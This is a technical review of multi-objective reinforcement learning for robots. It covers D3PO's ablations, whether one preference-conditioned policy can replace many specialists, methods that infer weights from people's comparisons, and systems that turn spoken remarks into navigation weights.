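The developers removed D3PO's parts one at a time and trained each version for 1.5 million steps on three simulated robots with two objectives each. These are the hypervolumes, in hundreds of thousands, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Diversity term | Humanoid | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early weighting | Yes | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Separate normalisation, then early weighting | Yes | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
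| Late weighting | No | 2.32 | 1.86 | 1.22 |
| Late weighting (full D3PO) | Yes | **3.76** | **1.91** | **1.30** |

The humanoid needed both changes. On Ant, the diversity term added only 3%, and on Hopper all the differences were small. Normalisation raised the humanoid's hypervolume by 1.17, and late weighting, which clips each objective separately, raised it by a further 1.09. These results don't support the developers' claim that separate clipping helps much more than normalisation, particularly on the humanoid.

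When either change was missing, the humanoid's Pareto front shrank to a single point. The developers interpret this as collapse to one behaviour, but a single point only means that one result dominated all the others. A policy that behaved differently under every setting, but badly under most, would also produce a single point. This may have happened with early weighting, where the diversity term pushed the policy to vary its actions.

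Raising the diversity term's multiplier from 0.01 to 1 had little effect on the humanoid's hypervolume, which stayed between 3.72 and 3.76. Setting α to 10, which requires ten times as much difference, lowered it to 3.20.

The developers also tried several non-linear ways to combine the objectives, which could in principle reach policies like the robot's D, but none trained reliably. The developers attribute this to PPO's clip range no longer limiting the updates properly when the effective weights keep changing. D3PO therefore still maximises a weighted sum and can't select D.

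### Benchmarks with up to nine objectives

In the main comparison, every algorithm had a total of 5 million steps on each continuous control task. The table shows expected utility. "Specialists" are methods that train a separate network for each trade-off.

| Task | Objectives | D3PO | Best other conditioned policy | Best specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | **248** | 233 | 234 |
| Hopper | 3 | **176** | 162 | 151 |
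| Ant | 2 | **398** | 216 | 134 |
| Ant | 3 | **222** | 136 | 109 |
| Humanoid | 2 | **556** | 367 | 354 |
| Building | 9 | **3,500** | 3,310 | 3,440 |

PCRL also trains a conditioned policy, and it deals with conflicting gradients by solving a small optimisation problem at every update. D3PO did better on all five robot tasks without that extra step, and PCRL didn't finish the building task within the five-day limit.

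In the building task, the agent heats 23 zones on three floors. Each floor has three objectives (energy cost, temperature errors and sudden changes in power), which makes nine in total. D3PO's hypervolume was 22% larger than the runner-up's, but its expected utility was less than 2% higher. An improvement of 2.2% on every objective is enough to enlarge a nine-dimensional volume by 22%, so the two figures are compatible. Only two competitors finished this task, so it is weak evidence about how the methods compare when there are many objectives.

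D3PO's expected utility does pair each requested weight with its own outcome. Its definition averages **w** · **v** over many weights, where **v** is the return of the policy when it receives those same weights. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, use the more common version, which credits the best result in the set whichever weight produced it. The delivery robot shows how much this matters:

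| Robot | Utility at the requested weights | Best utility in the set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of A, B and C for the weights | 7.73 | 7.73 | 42 |
| Does the same with the slider reversed | 3.18 | 7.73 | 42 |
| Always follows B | 6.50 | 6.50 | 42 |

Only the first score detects the reversed slider. But it is a single average, so it can hide a weight that has no effect, and a robot that ignores its weights still scores 6.50. The developers also built a demonstration in which a user moves sliders while a simulated robot runs. They provide videos for Hopper and Ant, but no measurements of how the returns change with each slider.

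### One policy or many specialists

A single network has to cover every trade-off, so it seems likely to do worse at each one than a network trained for that trade-off alone. Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues (2024) state this as an observed fact in *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity*. They use a conditioned policy to improve a large collection of specialists, and they keep that collection as the final product.

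Their source is *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PG-MORL, the evolutionary method that PD-MORL later beat on four of five robots. Xu and colleagues compared their specialists with a meta-policy, a compromise policy that they adapted to each set of weights with a little extra training. The meta-policy's hypervolume was 56% smaller than the specialists' on Walker and 10% smaller on HalfCheetah. Unlike a conditioned policy, a meta-policy doesn't take weights as an input. Xu and colleagues wrote that conditioned policies, including those of Abels and Yang, have the same shortcomings, but they didn't test one.

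They also argued that one continuous family of policies can't cover the Pareto front. On Walker, their best networks fell into four families with different gaits, and averaging the parameters of two networks worked only within a family. However, PG-MORL starts from several randomly initialised networks, and averaging unrelated networks usually fails even when they behave alike. The families may therefore partly reflect which starting network each policy descended from. A conditioned policy also doesn't need to average parameters, because the same parameters can produce different gaits for different preference weights.

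D3PO's results suggest the opposite. Its strongest competitor among the specialist methods, C-MORL, trains some policies on fixed weights and extends them to fill gaps in the front, storing up to 200 networks per task. On Ant with two objectives, these networks had 3.8 million parameters in total, compared with 23,000 for D3PO. D3PO's developers also noticed that earlier results for C-MORL and PG-MORL had counted the steps of only one of the six to eight parallel processes. They gave every method the same true total number of steps.

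A fixed total of training steps favours the single network, because what it learns under one set of weights can help with the others. If 200 specialists split 5 million steps evenly, each would get 25,000. With 5 million steps in total, PG-MORL learned almost nothing on the humanoid and had a hypervolume of zero. Štafa and colleagues gave PG-MORL 120 million steps on their version of that robot. D3PO's better results show that one network makes better use of limited experience, but specialists might still overtake it with much longer training.

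*Momba* is a harder test for the single network because PG-MORL had this much larger budget. Across seven robot tasks, Momba's one conditioned policy had a hypervolume about 35% larger than PG-MORL's. It matched PG-MORL's final result after 100,000 steps on Ant and 200,000 on the humanoid. CAPQL, the older algorithm that Momba builds on, fell short of PG-MORL on all three tasks with plotted training curves. Momba normalises the network's inputs and internal values, and its critic predicts a whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Enlarging CAPQL's critic without these changes didn't help. Earlier conditioned policies may therefore have lost because of how researchers trained them, not because one network can't hold enough behaviours.

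This result also complicates the view of D3PO's developers that premature weighting is the dominant failure of preference-conditioned learning, because Momba's critic learns returns that are already weighted, which is even earlier than in MOPPO. Momba doesn't use PPO's clipping, so late weighting could still be the right fix for PPO. Even with PPO, though, early weighting doesn't always produce a policy that ignores its weights. PROMO, the four-legged robot controller with three weights, applies them before clipping, and its returns followed the weights closely. It also fell less often in simulation than specialists trained separately. Mousa and colleagues found that the choice of which rewards the user controls mattered more. With posture and foot timing fixed, the robot fell in 6% of difficult trials. Other designs raised this to as much as 21.8% and made the weights less effective.

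Ordinary PPO learned faster than MOPPO in AMOR's tests, so a conditioned policy may still not be the best choice for someone who wants only one setting of the weights.

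## Inferring weights from a person's choices (Promptable Behaviors and its successors)

A conditioned policy is only useful to someone who can give it the right weights, and most people can't. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped* (2025) gives the example of four-legged robots. Most people don't know how a trot differs from a pace, so they can't specify a gait until they have seen a few, but they can say which of two gaits they prefer. Choosing between two is also easier than giving a numerical score after every episode, which the envelope agent needed to recover hidden weights.

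But learning from comparisons alone often takes hundreds or thousands of answers. Many of these methods learn a whole reward function from scratch. If the objectives are already known, the answers only have to determine one weight per objective.

### Two answers about the delivery robot

Suppose a user watches the delivery robot's policies in pairs and always picks the one with the higher utility under their own weights. If they choose the balanced policy B over the racing policy A, their speed weight must be below 2/3, and if they also choose B over the slow, safe policy C, it must be above 4/11. These two answers are enough to select B, although the exact weight could be anywhere between 4/11 and 2/3.

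People aren't that consistent, so most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better run only has a better chance of being chosen. If **R**(τ) is the vector of returns from a run τ, then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\mathbf{R}(\tau_1) - \mathbf{R}(\tau_2)\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At equal weights, B's utility is 6.5 and A's is 5, so the user picks B with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. The probability of picking B over C is the same, so the user gives both expected answers only 67% of the time. Mistakes are most common when the two runs are almost equally good. At a speed weight of 0.64, B's utility is only 0.24 higher than A's, and the user picks B 56% of the time. A wrong answer in that case does little harm.

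The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the user's answers most likely. For the two answers above, it finds a speed weight of 0.51.

### A robot that searches a house

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, CVPR 2024) applied this idea to a simulated home robot. The robot uses a camera to find an object, such as an apple, in an unfamiliar house. Its five objectives are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. Hwang and colleagues trained one conditioned policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses and then froze it, so the five weights hold everything the system learns about a user.

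The policy responds to its weights fairly well. When the researchers made one weight four times as large as each of the others, that objective's return was the highest of any setting they tried, apart from one tie. Policies trained separately for each priority were less reliable. The one for exploring the house found the object in 20% of episodes, compared with 68% for the conditioned policy with the same priority.

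Hwang and colleagues don't include success among the objectives because they consider it a default expectation. But the conditioned policy's success rate fell to 50% when safety had priority, so a user who asks for a careful robot also gets one that fails more often. The supplement to *Promptable Behaviors* also reports an odd result from a second simulator. With equal weights, the safety return was −3.2. When another objective had priority, the weight on safety fell from 0.20 to 0.07, but the safety return improved to between −1.9 and −1.5.

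### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Users can tell the system what they want in three ways. They can steer the robot through the task once, and the system then searches for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ -\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})$$

Inferring weights from a route is quick, but several weight vectors may explain the same route equally well. The system starts its search from several points and averages the results, which tends to pull the estimate towards equal weights.

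Users can also compare runs in pairs or groups. All the runs in a group come from the same weights, which makes it easier to see what distinguishes the groups. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights. The supplement proves that with five runs per group, the user will pick the wrong group at most 5% of the time. However, the proof assumes that the user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the system can find runs whose returns differ in the right proportions.

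Finally, users can write an instruction, and ChatGPT turns it into weights.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons from real people for five scenarios, such as being late for a meeting or not wanting to wake a child. They used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen. Five participants also watched pairs of runs, one made for a given scenario and the other for a different one, and said which better suited the first scenario. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

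| Input | Answers from the user | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Pairs of runs | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Pairs of runs | 500 | 0.90 | not tested |
| Groups of two runs | 25 | **0.94** | **65%** |
| Groups of five runs | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Group comparisons look like an improvement over comparing single runs. A person watches 100 runs whether they compare 50 pairs of single runs, 25 pairs of two-run groups or 10 pairs of five-run groups, but the group comparisons gave much more accurate weights from fewer answers.

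The other similarity scores are less impressive than they look. In the examples that the researchers gave ChatGPT, a typical set of weights is 0.6 for one objective and 0.1 for each of the others. Equal weights, which contain no information about the user, have a similarity of 0.71 to that set. If the experts' weights for the five scenarios followed the same pattern, inferring weights from a demonstration was no better than assuming equal weights, and inferring them from a written instruction was worse. Treating the experts' weights as the truth is also a little awkward, since the method exists because people find weights hard to choose.

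The human study avoids this problem, but it is small. Five scenarios give 20 ordered pairs, so if each participant judged each pair once, every win rate is based on 100 judgements and has a standard error of about five percentage points. The 65% win rate is clearly better than chance, but the 55% and 56% may not be, and the sample is too small to distinguish 65% from 60%. The participants also judged runs for scenarios written by the researchers, so the study didn't test whether the robot could learn what a person wanted for themselves.

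ChatGPT's result might improve if errors in the prompt's worked examples were corrected. Adding the examples to step-by-step reasoning lowered its similarity from 0.61 to 0.48. The prompt, printed in the supplement, lists safety as the fourth objective and looking at objects as the fifth. In two of the six examples, the explanation gives safety a weight of 0.6, but the answer puts the 0.6 in fifth place, which assigns it to looking at objects.

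### When the answers mislead

The Bradley–Terry model allows for occasional mistakes, but more answers don't fix other problems. The table shows what the model infers from five pairs of answers about the delivery robot.

| The user chooses | The reason | Fitted speed weight | The robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A, B over C | Equal weights | 0.51 | B |
| The same, but with all returns divided by 100 | Equal weights | 1 | A |
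| B over A, C over B | Equal weights, but B is noisy | 0 | C |
| D over B, D over C | Speed counts only if the safety return is at least 8 | 0.24 | C |
| A over B, later C over B | In a hurry at first, cautious later | 0.45 | B |

The second row changes only the units. The differences in utility are so small that the model predicts nearly random answers under any weights. The weights must sum to one, so they can't all grow to compensate, and the best fit is an extreme setting that contradicts one of the user's two answers. Something similar may explain the poor result with 50 pairs in *Promptable Behaviors*. The inferred weights had a concentration score of 0.800, the value the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) takes when one of five objectives has all the weight. Adding a factor for the user's consistency would help, but the system would have to estimate that too.

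The third row shows what happens when an objective is missing. The user dislikes noise, but the robot has no reward for being quiet, so the model treats speed as unimportant. The robot will then be slow even when nobody is home. The scenario with the sleeping child has the same problem. The nearest objective is safety, but the supplement defines the safety reward as a penalty for being near places the robot can't reach, and it applies only while the target object is in view. While the target is out of view, the robot can bump into furniture without losing any safety reward.

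In the fourth row, the user wants policy D, which no weighted sum selects. Their answers are consistent, but the model treats them as noise and selects C, which the user rejected. Repeating the same answers a hundred times wouldn't change the result.

The last user changes their mind between the two questions and gets B, which they turned down both times. Discarding old answers would help with lasting changes in taste, but for someone who is in a hurry every morning and cautious every night, the system would need to know the time of day. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume preferences are fixed and linear, and they plan to relax both assumptions.

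### Asking during training

*Promptable Behaviors* trains for every possible user before asking anyone questions. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that questions one user during training and focuses on the policies that user likes.

An earlier version of the paper, by Li and Guo (2024), explains the steps. The method first trains a set of policies with evenly spaced weights, without asking anything. Li and Guo found that earlier questions were useless, because the policies were still too poor for the answers to mean much. In each later round, the user compares one pair of policies. The first few pairs are random. After that, the method picks the two policies with the highest values of

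$$I(\pi) = \mu(\pi) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\sigma(\pi)\, n}{n_{\pi}}}$$

Here μ is the policy's predicted utility for this user, σ is the variance of that prediction, n is the total number of questions so far and $n_\pi$ is the number that involved this policy. So the method selects questions about policies that the user will probably like or that it has little information on. It then moves the training weights towards the preferred policies and trains again.

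The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't assume a weighted sum. It could therefore learn that a user likes D best. But the training step in the 2024 version uses weighted sums, so the method couldn't produce a policy like D if the first set didn't contain one. Li and Guo say that other scalarisations would fit the method too.

The ICML version compared the method with eight other algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot, seven standard control tasks and the design of a system of small power grids. On the four-legged robot, the method found running styles that were more natural and used less energy. However, a second user with different tastes needs another training run.

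In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a short paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Liu, Kong and Zhang try to make that extra training more efficient. A language model writes several simple reward functions for a task, and the agent first trains on all of them equally. The method then fits the weights to a person's comparisons, as *Promptable Behaviors* does, and adjusts the policy to the new weights. Ordinary retraining could make the policy temporarily worse at everything, so they add a term that steers each update along the Pareto front. They describe this as a safe path that avoids losses on any objective, which can't be strictly true, because moving along the front always lowers performance on at least one.

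They tested the method on four simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a window, with five runs each. It learned faster and more steadily than a method in which a language model writes the whole reward, and it beat an expert-designed reward at opening a cabinet door. But they measured only how often the robot completed the task, which every user wants. The results show that the method finds weights that work, but not whether a particular person would prefer those weights.

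### Learning the objectives as well

All these methods need a person or a language model to write a reward function for each objective. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) learns the reward functions from comparisons too. A teacher is given two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. A neural network learns a vector of rewards that explains the answers, and envelope Q-learning uses those rewards to train a policy conditioned on the weights.

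Because the question specifies the weights, each learned reward corresponds to a named objective. For example, asking "which is better if only speed matters?" ties the first reward to speed. Mu and colleagues also prove that questions about one objective at a time are enough to identify the whole Pareto front, including policies like D. However, the method requires a teacher who can answer consistently under any weights, and people find it hard to answer questions like "Which is better if speed matters 0.7 and safety 0.3?"

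In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study what an algorithm can learn from questions that don't mention weights. An expert compares two runs and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Most systems discard "incomparable" answers, and *Promptable Behaviors* lets users skip such questions. Drago and colleagues argue that these answers are informative because they show where the objectives conflict.

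An extended Bradley–Terry model covers all four answers. In this model, the expert tends to prefer a run when the sum of its advantages over the other run is large, and tends to answer "incomparable" when those advantages vary a lot between objectives. There is a proof that no model of this kind can both meet some basic requirements and make the fitting problem convex. A fitting algorithm can therefore get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, and the possible error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers.

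More seriously for users, the answers don't identify the individual objectives. With two objectives, the algorithm can recover them (apart from the overall size of the conflict between them) but can't determine which is which, so somebody has to watch the robot and label the sliders. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

Suppose the true objectives are speed, safety and energy saving, and one run is ahead of another by (3, 0, 0). The sum is 3 and the sum of squares is 9. Both are the same for (2, 2, −1), so the model gives the same probabilities for all four answers. One possible set of learned objectives is

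$$\hat r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-r_1 + 2r_2 + 2r_3), \quad \hat r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2r_1 - r_2 + 2r_3), \quad \hat r_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2r_1 + 2r_2 - r_3)$$

These three learned objectives explain every answer as well as the true ones do. But a user who puts all the weight on the first one gets a robot that is rewarded for safety and energy saving and penalised for speed. Equal weights still produce the intended behaviour, because the learned objectives have the same sum as the true ones. Drago and colleagues prove that weights close enough to equal also lead to Pareto-optimal policies. The guarantee weakens as more of the weight goes to a single objective, which is where a user would expect the clearest effect.

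When the objectives are known, by contrast, a user can look at inferred weights, such as 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety, and correct them if they are wrong. This is a good reason to write the objectives by hand where possible, even if the weights are inferred from comparisons.

### Teachers who disagree, and teachers who are programs

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function for each teacher instead of one for each named quality. If Anna likes fast running and Ben likes calm, efficient movement, the weights set how much each teacher counts. A user can understand "60% Anna, 40% Ben", but can't see what Anna's reward function measures, because it is a neural network.

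Keeping the teachers apart helped a great deal, as agents that pooled all the answers into one reward function, or averaged the teachers' learned rewards, made almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards, and also worked with three and four teachers. Compared with the method of Mu and colleagues, its hypervolume was 62% larger on a one-legged hopper and about the same on three other tasks. However, LEMUR trains six separate policies instead of one conditioned policy, and each teacher's score comes from the policy that suits that teacher best.

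The teachers in these experiments were programs that computed the true weighted reward of each clip and chose the clip with the higher reward, like the scripted teacher in Mu and colleagues' experiments. This makes results easy to measure, but it also guarantees that the weighted-sum assumption is correct. Such a teacher will never favor policy D or account for an objective that nobody wrote down. The main version of LEMUR is even given each teacher's weights over the underlying rewards, though Adikari and colleagues report that it still finds good compromises without them.

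Researchers often add flaws to scripted teachers. LEMUR still performed reasonably when 15% of the answers were flipped at random. Siddique (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used synthetic teachers that were short-sighted or gave perturbed answers, and the method still learned policies that balanced efficiency and fairness. These are useful tests, but random flips are the easy case because they average out over many answers. The errors from the user who wants D don't average out, because under the model's assumptions that user's answers are wrong in the same direction every time.

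In their one experiment with human teachers, Adikari and colleagues acted as the two teachers themselves. Each had a short written goal and took less than 30 minutes to answer 200 questions about pairs of clips of a running robot. Training on one teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low, crouched gait. LEMUR learned a compromise between the two. At this pace of up to nine seconds per answer, a person would need almost ten hours to answer the 3,900 questions that each scripted teacher answered by default. LEMUR also learned adequate policies from 260 questions per scripted teacher, which would take a person about 40 minutes.

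## Turning everyday language into weights on a navigating robot

Answering hundreds of questions is tedious, and most people would rather tell a robot what they want. *Promptable Behaviors* let them do that, but it turned each instruction into a single set of weights for every situation. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a system whose weights change with the scene. Three off-the-shelf AI models turn a person's remarks and the robot's camera images into four weights, and a preference-conditioned policy uses those weights to drive the robot.

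### From a remark to a path

In one trial, a Toyota home-assistance robot drives through part of a supermarket, and the user has asked it to stay as far from people as possible.

First, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the camera image in a fixed format. It gives the type of room, the objects and their rough distances, whether people are present, and whether the light is bright, gentle or low. It also describes what is going on in a sentence or two.

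Next, a language model compares the remark with this description and with the rules it has stored. It can add a rule, change one, or delete one that the remark contradicts. It checks that a new rule doesn't conflict with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions, and it stores an explanation with each rule. Here the rule would be something like "in the supermarket, when people are present, stay as far from them as possible".

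A second language model, the translator, then picks the rules that fit the current scene and gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each of four objectives: taking a short route, keeping away from obstacles, keeping away from people, and speed. When a person is in view, the weight on keeping away from people is at least 0.8.

Finally, the policy uses the weights to steer the robot. With the request, the robot kept an average distance of 1.23 metres from people, compared with 0.94 metres without it, and its route grew from 2.31 to 3.28 metres.

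The policy keeps driving with the latest weights until the slower models produce new ones. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) describes this as a general design for such robots, because vision-language models can take several seconds to answer while a motion controller typically needs about ten updates a second. In the supermarket system, describing the scene alone takes 2.2 seconds on average. Someone walking towards the robot at a slow 0.5 metres per second covers 1.1 metres in that time, so they may have passed before the robot starts to give them more room. Sethuraman and colleagues don't report how long the two language models take.

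### Training the navigation policy

The policy comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024), which trained it with PD-MORL in a simulator. In each episode, the robot had to drive 6 to 12 metres past a standing person and three obstacles. It received the goal's position, the person's position and 30 distance readings from a laser scanner.

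The reward for reaching the goal without a collision always has a weight of 1, so users can't turn it down. The adjustable objectives were keeping away from people, saving time and copying a demonstrated route. Each gives a penalty between 0 and −10 per step, which puts the weights on a common scale. If the person is d metres away, the distance reward is

$$r_{\text{distance}} = -10\left(\frac{2-d}{2-0.3}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } d \le 2$$

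and zero beyond 2 metres. Standing 1 metre away costs about 3.5 points per step, and each step also costs 10 points for time, before weighting. A collision costs 1,000.

De Heuvel and colleagues tested 33 weight settings with 100 simulated runs each, and the robot reached its goal every time without a collision. With all the adjustable weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained only to reach the goal safely. Agents trained without PD-MORL's additions succeeded in only 45% to 55% of runs, but they also used a different learning algorithm because TD3 didn't work without the additions.

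For the language system, Sethuraman and colleagues replaced the demonstrated-route objective with two others, speed and distance from obstacles. They don't give the reward formulas for the new objectives or repeat the 33-setting test, so the evidence that the new policy responds to its weights comes from the robot trials.

### What the rules add

A user who reads the rule "stay far from people in the supermarket" can tell whether the system has understood them, which is much harder to do from a weight of 0.8. They can also correct the rule without knowing what the weights mean.

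Rules also let preferences depend on the situation. One rule can make the robot hurry when the house is empty, and another can make it careful when children are around. But rules can only use conditions that the system records. It could learn to drive slowly in low light, but it could not learn to drive slowly after 10 p.m., because it doesn't record the time.

Other recent robots use similar middle layers. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) turns the comments of people with paralysis into readable decision trees for an assistive robot. In a study with ten users, this took less physical and mental effort than a traditional method. *CarryOn* (2026) stores preferences between conversations and lets users revise them. When it made sandwiches for users who had changed their minds, it followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks.

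Sethuraman and colleagues asked 24 people to write down how a robot should behave in four indoor scenes. Two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, turned the comments into rules. On a seven-point scale, the participants gave Mistral's rules 6.35 for being easy to interpret and GPT-4o's 6.08. They gave Mistral's explanations 5.88 and GPT-4o's 5.29.

The ratings are good, but the study made the task easier by telling participants to comment on route length, distance and speed, which are exactly what the weights cover. The participants also never saw a robot act on their comments.

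### How accurate each stage is

The vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the room type correctly in 98.6% of 70 test images but detected only 53.6% of the objects, and the best of the six models tested detected 54.2%. A rule about glass bottles has no effect if the model doesn't detect the bottles. The test also didn't cover lighting, distances or the presence of people, although the rules depend on all three.

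Scenes with several moving people are even harder. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models, including Gemini 2.0, where people were going and how they were interacting with a robot. Every model did worse than a simpler rule-based program. These models are now several generations old, so newer ones would probably do better on both tests.

For the final evaluation, the researchers chose target weights of 0, 0.5 or 1 for 27 scenes and ran all three stages on comments from the user study. The table shows the average error for each weight.

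| Translator | Short route | Obstacle distance | Human distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

If the three targets were equally common, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.33, so Mistral did well. Gemini's error of 0.81 for human distance means it usually put the weight near the wrong end of the scale. A robot using those weights would tend to ignore people when asked to avoid them.

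### The robot trials

The researchers ran the robot five times under each condition in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. The baseline was the same policy without any preference from the user. The last column is the average route length divided by the average speed.

| Place | Request | Speed (m/s) | Distance from people (m) | Route (m) | Approximate time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
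| Office | None | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 | 12 |
| | Avoid people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 16 |
| | Slow down near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 | 31 |
| Home | None | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 | 14 |
| | Avoid people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 | 43 |
| | Be efficient | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 33 |
| Supermarket | None | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 | 12 |
| | Avoid people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 | 27 |
| | Avoid glass bottles | 0.19 | no people present | 2.59 | 14 |

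Every request improved the measure it targeted. For example, the robot's distance from the bottles rose from 0.94 to 1.06 metres. But the side effects were large. Asking the robot to avoid people also slowed it down in all three places, by more than half in the kitchen.

When told to be efficient, the robot took a 9% shorter route but needed more than twice as much time, and it stayed almost as far from the person as when it was told to avoid people. Sethuraman and colleagues count this as a success because they define efficiency as a short route, but most people who ask a robot to be efficient would be annoyed by the delay.

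### Finding the stage that failed

Several faults could explain the slow "efficient" robot. The scene description might have been wrong. The system might have kept an earlier rule about avoiding people, or the translator might have chosen a poor weight for speed. The policy might also have responded badly to good weights. The paper doesn't report the rules or the full set of weights for these runs, so we can't tell which fault was responsible.

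The tests of separate stages don't settle this, because they used different scenes and none involved a moving robot. The 27-scene test combines mistakes in the description, the rule and the numbers into one error. A better test would replace one stage at a time with a correct answer. If the robot still moves very slowly when an engineer types in sensible weights, the policy is at fault, but if it speeds up, the fault is in an earlier stage. The system suits this test because people can read and edit the output of every stage before the policy.

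A rule can be wrong even when the language model parses the words correctly. If a remark doesn't mention a place, the system fills in the context from the camera. Someone who says "keep away from people" in the supermarket may mean everywhere, but the rule could apply only to supermarkets.

Vague remarks are another problem. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, deal with them by combining what a person says with a physical correction, such as a nudge of a car's steering wheel. For each weight θ, a language model suggests a change μ and states how confident it is. The system then updates the weight as follows:

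$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}\,\Delta\Phi + \frac{1}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}\,\mu$$

Here ΔΦ is the change that the nudge made to a feature, such as distance from traffic cones. A larger Λ keeps the system closer to its current estimate, and σ² is large when the language model is uncertain. With Λ = 1 and a clear remark (σ² = 0.1), the suggested change counts for 91% and the nudge for 9%. With a vague remark (σ² = 10), these percentages are reversed.

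In simulations with tidy remarks, language alone worked about as well as the combination. But when 15 non-experts used a driving simulator, the combination learned significantly more accurate weights than language alone. The non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one weight. Participants in the navigation study were told what to comment on, so their remarks were probably easier for the system to interpret than those it would hear in a real home.

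The numbers can also be wrong relative to each other. *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a user's requests into weights for a controller, which plans a short stretch ahead and minimises a weighted sum of costs. Language models are unreliable at choosing raw weights, so the model rates the importance of each cost from 0 to 10, and the system divides each rating by the average to get its weight. This worked in every trial for five of six requests, but "be smoother" failed in two trials out of ten because the model raised the ratings for path-following more than those for smoothness. For example, if all five ratings start at 5 and the model raises the two for smoothness to 7 and the two for path-following to 9, the average rises to 7.4 and each smoothness weight falls from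 1 to 0.95.

The same could happen in the supermarket system, whose four weights don't have to sum to one. The paper doesn't say whether the policy rescales them. If it does, setting all four to 1 has the same effect as setting all four to 0.5. If it doesn't, setting them to 1 gives the user's preferences twice as much influence relative to reaching the goal.

### A few weights or the whole sentence

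Four weights can't express much. When a user asks the robot to avoid glass bottles, the system raises the weight on obstacle distance, which applies to shelves as well as bottles. None of the weights corresponds to a request like "Pass me on the left."

The alternative is to give the sentence directly to the policy. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements. They can in principle follow any request, but in practice they may barely use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with them. The task was usually clear from the scene.

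In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robots new instructions in familiar scenes. The best of the three main models carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of trials and the old task from its training in 60.9%. Running the model alongside a second one that is given no instruction, and exaggerating the difference between their actions, raised its success rate on new instructions to 21.7%.

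A policy can ignore its weights too, as D3PO's developers found, but this is easier to detect because an engineer can list weight settings that cover the whole range and run them all in simulation. No comparable list of sentences exists. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses both language and weights for cars. Its driving model receives style instructions directly, and weights on safety, efficiency and comfort appear only in the reward used to fine-tune it. The passenger can give instructions more freely but has no weights to check.

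Other systems keep a readable layer and extend what it can express. *NORM-Nav* (2026) turns spoken requests into costs around particular objects on the robot's map, so a user can say how to pass one object without changing how the robot treats the rest. The language model in Hey Robot can write a new cost function when the existing ones don't cover a request, such as following the nearest person. This takes about 7 seconds, compared with 3 for changing weights, and the new function isn't always right. When asked to maximise the distance to the nearest person, the model once wrote a function that minimised it.

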